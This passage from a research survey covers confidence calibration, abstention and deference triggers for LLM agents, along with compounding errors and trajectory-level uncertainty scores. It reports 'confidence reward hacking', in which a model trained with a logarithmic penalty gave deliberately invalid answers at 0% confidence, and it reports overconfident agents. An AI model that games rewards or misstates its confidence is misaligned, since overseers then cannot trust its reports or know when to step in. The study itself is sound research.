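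*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got only 82.9% right. A rule to defer below 90% confidence would have missed every error. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. With irrelevant documents added, these figures were 93.5% and 88.9%. The test is small, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true overconfidence is probably lower. Still, the two models would need very different thresholds.

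Reasoning can improve or worsen stated confidence. On the age-at-death questions, reasoning models had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, although the two groups' predictions were about equally good. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 also did worst at its lowest reasoning setting. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compared confidence before and after solving a problem, found the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic questions. After the model worked through the problem, its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. A long argument for a wrong answer may make that answer look better supported. For agents, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

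### Whether models abstain when they should

Some systems have no separate uncertainty score and rely on the model to abstain when it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that omits the dog's weight. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on how often they abstained. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. These reasoning models often filled in the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort also made GPT-5.4 models abstain less when handling instructions to robots.

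The newest models can abstain very often, but not always for the right reason. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about satellite images. When the evidence was insufficient, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. On questions that required recognising something in the images, Opus 5.5 abstained in 4.2% of runs and Astra in 38.8%. Astra had not viewed an image in most of the runs where it abstained on these questions, so those abstentions provide little evidence of what it could have worked out from the images.

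Counting abstentions is not enough to judge whether a model defers appropriately. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, then asked them again with the right option replaced by a wrong one. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 points on average. A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to abstain both times, so the small increase doesn't necessarily show a weak response to the missing answer.

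*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a broken tool, so that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. Skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to skill at stopping. Some agents stopped too late, for example by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

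### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, that reward is indifferent to confidence, so nothing discourages confident errors. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². The reward therefore encourages the model both to state its confidence accurately and to find answers that are more likely to be right.

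Some calibration rewards don't have both properties. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic and the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 30% confidence in that answer yields an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while deliberately giving an invalid answer with 0% confidence yields 0. In a toy task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give such invalid answers, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy 0%. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the calibration error was 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this "confidence reward hacking" can also arise on practical datasets, and proves that certain conditions rule it out.

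*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has little variation to work with when a model starts out stating the same few confidence values nearly every time. Fine-tuning open-weight models to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

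Training a model simply to abstain has been less successful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model before and after such training. Correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. The training had mostly made the model answer less often, which a developer could achieve by moving the threshold for answering.

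### Access and cost

Many commercial interfaces hide token probabilities, which rules out sequence probability and P(True). Semantic entropy can still be estimated by counting how many sampled answers share each meaning, as in the worked example. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well as one that uses token probabilities.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for an agent, however. Ten proposals at each of 50 steps means 500 proposals instead of 50, and grouping ten answers can take up to 90 checks of whether one implies another. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples by stopping once the estimate is good enough. A builder with access to the model's activations can instead use a probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single pass. Builders can also limit repeated sampling to actions that are hard to undo.

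| Signal | Access needed | Added cost per decision | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none for a single answer | Confident errors, and false alarms when many phrasings are possible |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, if the builder can resample | About nine more answers, plus grouping | Errors the model repeats every time, and false alarms when many answers are good |
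| P(True) | Probability of the token "True" | One short query | Errors the model also approves on review |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short query | Overconfidence on hard tasks, with scores bunched near 100% |

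## Accounting for errors that feed on themselves

Each score in the previous sections applies to a single question, answer or action, but an agent's actions also change its later inputs. If it drops the wrong table, for example, the next query returns an error message. The command also stays in the agent's context, along with any reason the agent gave for it. An agent that starts with familiar inputs can therefore create unfamiliar ones.

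### How fast errors can grow

The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver and picks the wrong action in a fraction e of the recorded situations. After one mistake, the car may be somewhere the good driver never went. The recordings offer no guidance there, so the program may go on making mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound. Over T steps that each cost at most 1, the program's extra cost compared with the expert can be as high as

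T² × e.

With an average error rate of e = 0.1% per step, a run of T = 100 steps contains 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes stay isolated. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong until the first mistake, and every step after that is also wrong, the average rises to about 4.9 wrong steps. The average is higher still if all the mistakes fall on the first step. That step then goes wrong 10% of the time and ruins all 100 steps when it does, so an average run contains 10 wrong steps, which is T² × e.

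The cost can grow linearly if the program learns from the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, which lets the program act, asks the expert what to do in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. If e is now the error rate in the program's own situations, the extra cost is at most

u × T × e,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see why, compare a run that the program controls throughout with one in which the expert takes the last step, then the last two steps, and so on. Each comparison changes one decision. The program gets that decision wrong with average probability e, at an added cost of at most u, and there are T comparisons to add up.

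For deference, u is the damage an error does when a mentor takes over one step after it. If an agent erases a database that has no backup, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

Pretraining resembles learning from the recordings, because the model learns to continue text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks gives a model practice in situations it reached itself. But this training rewards success instead of supplying the expert's action, so the linear bound doesn't directly apply.

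### What the independent-error calculation leaves out

A simpler calculation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability, whatever happened before, and that one error ruins the task. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length at which a model with step accuracy p succeeds with probability s:

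length = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success, the feasible task length is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

The calculation leaves out recovery. If the agent corrected half of its errors, the rate of lasting errors would fall to 0.5% per step and the success rate would rise to 61%. Real agents do recover, and *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 agent traces that contain errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the traces where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. The independent-error calculation would put all three figures at zero. The 60.0% figure may be higher than the other two partly because easy tasks are easier both to recover in and to complete.

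The calculation also ignores errors that make later errors more likely. These don't change the 37%, because a run without errors never reaches the higher error rate. But they add errors to the other runs. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 10% after the first error, the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 4.3. An agent that could have recovered from one error then has several to deal with.

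### Planting errors in a model's history

To test whether errors make later errors more likely, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and "apple" is worth −30, the right answer is −18. Any failure is therefore a failure to execute the plan the model was given.

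They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just one early mistake counted repeatedly. It could have come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

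When all of the earlier answers were right, larger models did better, and three models with between 235 billion and about a trillion parameters were nearly perfect. When some were wrong, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which a model's own earlier errors in its context raise its error rate. In this test, greater size largely solved the problem of long contexts but did not remove self-conditioning.

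Thinking mode did remove the effect of earlier errors. In this mode, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning does so before each answer. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest a possible role for the setup, which deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started fresh on each turn and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers.

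Other remedies were weaker. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Asking models to recheck the previous total helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. This suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent may need an instruction from much earlier.

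Keeping a running total is far simpler than an agent's work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what went wrong, and nobody inserted the errors deliberately.

### Wrong drafts and contextual drag

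Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. Each problem came with one or two failed attempts, and the prompt told the model to check each attempt and then write a correct solution. The table gives accuracy on ten problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem.

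| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.2% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | Not tested |

GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66.2% to 25.0% when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as wrong. The label lowered this model's accuracy further on all four sets of competition problems, but raised it on science and general-knowledge questions. Nemotron-32B lost only 7 points with the label. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing here, although GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two other competitions. The AIME 2024 set has only ten problems, so its exact figures mean little, but most open-weight models also did worse on the larger question sets.

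Wrong drafts also influenced the form of the new solutions. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one were.

Recognising the mistake did not always let a model recover from it. When GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the AIME draft to be wrong, it solved 28.5% of the problems, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. Nemotron-32B, by contrast, solved 93.3% after recognising the mistake and 83.8% without a draft. These comparisons make the models look better than they are, because they leave out the answers where the model missed the mistake. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error. Its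 accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it became worse at using correct drafts.

Similarly, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents running on small language models often repeat a call right after it fails. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the error stopped exact repeats when the model always chose its most likely output. The wording of the failed call therefore seems to prompt the repeat, even when the model has the error message.

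### Wrong values that persist

Errors can also last without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking mode off. At each step, the model received a record and wrote a line with a running count of the records, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. Scoring each part separately showed which one failed.

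Without irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two test machines 63% of all lines had a wrong count. On the same machine, the model got the code or the sum wrong on about 0.6% of the steps where they applied, compared with 0.8% without the irrelevant text.

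In a second experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and never corrected it. When each later record came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. A single reminder was less reliable. After one, 8 of the 15 runs where irrelevant text had disrupted the count recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

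Conversations can go wrong in a similar way. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the splitting did little harm by itself. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others.

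*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) directly tests the effect of a model's own earlier replies. Given the same user messages, GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of 48 mathematics problems with its earlier replies in the context and 90% without them.

Researchers still dispute the cause and extent of the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand, not a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and still found losses, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that thinking raised scores on multi-turn tasks by 7 to 14 points in all five model families that allowed it to be switched on and off.

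### Why the results on reasoning models conflict

Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected by wrong running totals, but Qwen3-32B lost 24 points after a wrong AIME draft. Both results come from the same model family, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of the conflict.

| Study | Errors in the context | What the model needs from the earlier text | Effect on reasoning models |
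|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Wrong totals, without any working | Nothing, since the user's messages contain every word to add up | None for Qwen3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | A written solution to the same hard problem | Nothing, but the prompt requires the model to check it | Large for most open-weight models, small for GPT-5 and Gemini |
| Laban and Hayashi | The model's own early guesses | The user's requirements, mixed with those guesses | Large for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 |

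A bare wrong number gives a model no argument to follow, and the model can work out the right total without using its earlier answers. A wrong proof gives it an approach to a problem it may not be able to solve on its own. Deleting old reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also removed the thinking traces from their drafts and kept only the written solutions.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that both reasoning models and ordinary ones are less accurate on later parts of a long answer when more of the earlier parts are wrong. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with planted errors would provide, because a hard question can cause errors both early and late.

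An agent's history usually resembles a wrong draft more than a list of numbers. If an agent has written that it checked an address and found a disposable database, that note becomes a reason for every later command. Thinking mode may therefore protect agents less than the running-total result suggests. The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are encouraging, but those tests used mathematics problems with one or two drafts, not long runs.

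### What this means for a trigger

Suppose an agent decides at step 10 that a live database is a test copy. At step 40, its commands may be exactly right for a test copy and its explanations may fit the commands, so each step looks ordinary even though the agent is wrong about the database. Serval measured how steps can be correct while the state they assume is wrong, but only in an 8-billion-parameter model. In that test, a trigger that scored the codes and sums would have fired no more often after the count went wrong than before. Comparing each step with the trajectory so far may not help either, because the earlier steps contain the same error.

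In a travel-booking example from *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. Every later suggestion fits that record, so the error goes unnoticed until the user rejects one. The paper's method then estimates which earlier interpretation ruled out the flight the user wanted, and removes that interpretation or asks the user to confirm it. The method needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative, but it starts only after a visible failure.

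Şenol tested whether a monitor could give a warning sooner. Three models tracked budgets, stock and similar quantities through 100-turn conversations. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. Logical coherence and agreement among repeated answers fell much less than accuracy, and the wording of repeated answers became more alike. No score gave a reliable early warning across the models. A single conversation also has too little data to reveal any but a very large drop, which limits what a trigger can gain by combining scores from many steps.

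Whether a model grows more confident as it drifts is less certain. Şenol found that repeated answers became more similar, which suggests growing confidence, but had complete data on this only for GPT-4o-mini. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy is lower on false claims that follow other false claims, which is also consistent with growing confidence, but the finding comes from small models. Neither study measured an agent's confidence in its actions, so applying the claim to frontier-scale agents is an extrapolation.

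A builder can avoid relying on the transcript by keeping important facts outside it. In Şenol's long conversations, replacing the history with a verified summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. The summary came from a program that knew the right answers, and deployed agents rarely have such a program. But some facts are easy to verify. Before a destructive command, the software running the agent could query the server to check which database it holds, and defer if the result differs from the agent's notes.

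Deleting mistakes from the transcript is riskier. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that this can make matters worse. If an agent drops a table and the software then removes that command from the agent's history, the agent may act as if the table still existed.

A late handover can also pass the error on to the mentor, because in a system like ReDAct the larger model may read the same transcript. Many of the drafts that misled models in the contextual-drag experiments came from other models, so a mentor model could be misled too. A builder can test for this by giving the mentor some failed runs twice, once with the full transcript and once with only the task and the verified current state.

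## Turning step scores into a judgement of the whole trajectory

A mistake early in a run can leave every later step looking ordinary, so a trigger that scores each step separately may never fire. The alternative is to estimate the chance that the whole run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Combining the step scores doesn't determine that chance, even if each score is perfectly calibrated.

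### Calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and a run succeeds only if both steps do. Out of 100 runs, ten fail at the first step and ten at the second. If the same ten runs fail at both steps, 90 runs succeed. If the failures are unrelated, about one run fails at both steps, so about 81 succeed. If no run fails at both steps, 80 succeed. A score of 90% at every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

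Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, which is 1, 0 and −0.11 in the three cases above. The range of possible success rates for the whole trajectory widens with more steps. If 50 steps each succeed 99% of the time, multiplying their probabilities gives 61%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

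For longer runs, Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the product's error. Each step after the first has one success rate among runs with no failure so far and another among all runs. The product can differ from the true rate by at most the sum of the absolute differences between these two rates. When the same 10 of 100 runs fail both steps, the second step succeeds in 100% of the runs that passed the first step and 90% of all runs. The limit is therefore 10 percentage points, and the actual error is 9.

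The measurements come from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores through text commands. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it left the agent no further from its goal, according to an expert planner.

| Steps | Product of the step success rates | Share of runs with no wrong step | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% | 23.3 points |
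| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% | 75.7 points |

The product was too low both times, as expected when errors tend to occur in the same runs. By step 50 the limit was too loose to be useful. In these figures, a run with one wrong step also counts as failed, so they don't measure the chance that an agent that can recover from mistakes will finish the task.

Overconfident step scores, by contrast, make the product too high. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's stated confidence across chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 on single questions to 0.36–0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation. A builder working with short runs should therefore correct the step scores first, but in 50-step runs the correlation matters too.

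### Ways to combine the scores

Suppose an agent's confidence over five steps is 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95. The trajectory's score could be the average (0.85), the minimum (0.50), the last score (0.95) or the product (0.39). The average can hide a single bad step, since 49 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.50 still average 0.94. The minimum reflects the bad step, but a longer run is more likely to contain a low score even if nothing is wrong. The last score leaves out the doubtful step. The product falls with every step scored below 1, so it partly measures the run's length.

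Other methods learn how to combine the steps. SAUP weights each step according to the agent's situation, so that uncertainty at a critical moment counts for more. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, another method that Lin and colleagues review, fits a simple model that estimates the probability of success from features of the whole run. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests searching for patterns over time, such as low confidence during retrieval steps, and checking for them during the run.

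Propagation methods follow uncertainty from one decision to the next. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split it into two parts:

uncertainty of the current decision = uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed + uncertainty inherited from the earlier decisions

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose database A or database B, and then always deletes old records from the one it chose. Given the choice, the deletion is certain, so scoring that step alone gives zero uncertainty. But the choice determined which records were deleted, so the deletion step inherits the choice's 1 bit of uncertainty.

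To estimate the inherited part, Duan and colleagues sample several decisions at each step, follow one of them and measure how much the others differ from it. If the samples are all similar, the next step inherits little uncertainty. They average the result over several complete runs and adjust for length. UProp's AUROC was 2.3% to 11% higher than that of single-turn methods combined across steps, in tests on operating-system tasks and multi-step questions with models including DeepSeek-V3.

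UProp shares two weaknesses of semantic entropy. It counts a choice between equally good options as uncertainty, and it misses a mistake that the agent makes in every sample.

The methods also differ in when a trigger can use them.

| Method | When the score is available |
|---|---|
| Average, minimum or product so far | After each proposed action |
| Last step | At the end, because until then it is only the current step's score |
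| Learned features of the whole run | After the run, unless the builder fits a version to partial runs |
| UProp as published | After several complete sampled runs |
| Agreement among complete reruns | After the original run and the reruns |

A run's total length isn't available to a live trigger, so a test that includes it makes the trigger look better than it is. Lin and colleagues used the number of steps taken so far to predict whether an agent would answer a question correctly, and got an AUROC of 0.562. Adding the total length raised it to 0.645, because runs that reached the step limit usually failed.

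### Which single-turn methods transfer to agents

Oh and colleagues averaged scores over whole runs to get the AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 mentioned in the first section. Each agent made one attempt at each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks gave the best result. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96.5% of the telecom tasks, so its AUROCs there are based on about four failures.

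Oh and colleagues also tracked average uncertainty as the runs progressed. It did not reliably separate failures from successes, and on telecom tasks it fell more sharply near the end of the failed runs. They argue that plain averaging overlooks what an agent learns. An agent that is unsure which order a customer means should become less uncertain after asking, but the average still includes its earlier uncertainty. They sketch a score that subtracts the information gained from questions and lookups and adds the uncertainty of other actions.

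In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared more methods on GPT-4o mini, MiniMax-M3 and three open-weight models of 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, and the retail, telecom and airline tasks from τ²-bench. For each task they recorded one run at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely output, and three reruns with some randomness. They used each score to predict whether the temperature 0 run succeeded.

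The "mean" column below takes the best version of each method for every combination of model and dataset, then averages the results.

| Method | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Asking the model whether the run succeeded | One query | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on the types of action | Three reruns | 0.705 | 0.849 |
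| Agreement between final messages | Three reruns and six small-model comparisons | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, judged by another model | Three reruns and three queries | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These means overstate the performance of methods with many versions, because a builder has to choose a version before seeing the results. The effect is largest for token probabilities. On the τ²-bench tasks, the best single way of combining them had an average AUROC of only 0.53. Rules adapted from SAUP, which were not the original method, did worse, with 0.434 at best.

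Changing the aggregation rule or the task could reverse how a score ranked successes and failures. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average sequence probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.725, but the same score from the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.228. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum of another probability score worked on retail tasks (0.72) but tended to rank failures above successes on telecom tasks (0.24), so a trigger moved from retail to telecom would have tended to interrupt the runs that were going to succeed.

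Applying P(True) to the whole run, which means asking the model about its own run, was the best low-compute method overall, but it was unreliable. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL-v4 and from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. With only 50 airline tasks, small differences between methods mean little.

Agreement among reruns did well, but results varied with the measure, the model and the task. One of the better measures compares the set of action types in two runs. If the first run looks up an order and refunds it, and a rerun does the same but also cancels it, the runs share two of three action types and score 2/3. This measure ignores the details of each command, so in the July 2026 accident it would have counted a rerun with the correct database address as complete agreement. A judge that compares outcomes could detect the difference. Judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.868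 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on telecom tasks, where the agent succeeded only 11% of the time and most comparisons were between two failures.

Reruns are also hard to use before an action. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the transcript fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action on airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.588. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to come from letting the reruns finish. They can finish safely in a simulator, but on a real task they could send a second refund or delete another file.

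### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to estimate the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared these estimates with a simple model whose only input was the number of steps taken so far. The short tasks were 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Each took at most six steps. The long tasks were ALFWorld episodes of up to 50 steps. In the last two columns, a positive gap means stated confidence was higher than the actual success rate.

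| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | Above the step number | 0.495 | +25 points | +61 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 points | +83 points |

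Stated confidence was clearly better than the step counter only for Gemini, whose runs were so short that the step number carried almost no information. On ALFWorld the counter was much better, because successful runs tend to finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit. Llama's confidence ranked runs worse than chance, since it was usually higher in runs that failed.

The step counter is a hard baseline to beat but a poor way to decide when to defer on dangerous actions. It calls a mentor when a task has taken too long, which doesn't require measuring uncertainty. It gives a destructive command and a harmless one the same score if both occur at step 3.

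All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, and more so than at the start. This is probably partly because the runs still going at step 41 are mostly the ones going badly, and the agents don't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. Gemini's runs averaged 2.7 steps, and its late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. All the evidence from long runs comes from models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, so applying the finding to long runs by frontier-scale agents is an extrapolation.

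Confidence in individual actions gave little warning either. In ALFWorld episodes that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' average confidence in the wrong action was above 84%. In about 60% of these episodes the agent later recovered the lost progress, as measured by the remaining plan, but it finished the task in only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama because the detour had used up too many steps.

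### Measuring calibration at checkpoints

To measure calibration during a run, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. The evaluator records the estimated probability of success at chosen steps, groups similar estimates into bins and compares each bin with the final outcomes:

checkpoint calibration error = Σ (share of checkpoints in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average estimate in the bin|

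This needs only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps.

Pooling all the steps can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success, but 80% of runs at step 1 eventually succeed and only 40% of those that reach step 40 do. With equal numbers of checkpoints at the two steps, the pooled success rate is 60% and the measured error is zero. Yet the estimate is 20 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 40, so a trigger based on it would be too cautious at step 1 and not cautious enough at step 40.

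Lin and colleagues saw a similar result on HotpotQA. Adjusting Qwen2.5-32B's estimates to match the pooled success rates cut the checkpoint error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at late steps. They therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each step and the number of runs that reached it. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome.

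The same adjustment gave Llama's estimates on ALFWorld a checkpoint error below 0.001 but an AUROC of only 0.498, because it made them almost identical across runs.

### Scores that pass the usual tests

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a series of estimates can do well on all the standard metrics and still be badly scaled for deferral. This is partly because, as the first section explained, AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates, and a score can be calibrated without being informative. The Brier score penalises both faults, but evaluators often apply it to a single summary of the run. Estimates of 90% and then 10% have the same average as 50% and 50%, so a Brier score computed on the average can't distinguish them. A trigger that fires below 20% would stop the first run at its second step but never stop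 the other.

Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, rates the estimate at every step against the final outcome:

score = Σ wₜ × S(Fₜ, Y)

Fₜ is the estimated chance of success at step t, and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score when the estimate equals the true probability, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and by default are larger for earlier steps, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-step run. Raghu and colleagues prove that only estimates equal to the true chance of success at every step achieve the best possible score on average.

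Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, recalibrated agents' stated confidence on τ²-bench. AUROC changed by about 0.3 standard errors, while a score that rates every step changed by about 43 standard errors. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have seen no reason to recalibrate, although the same threshold would have triggered deference on different steps after recalibration.

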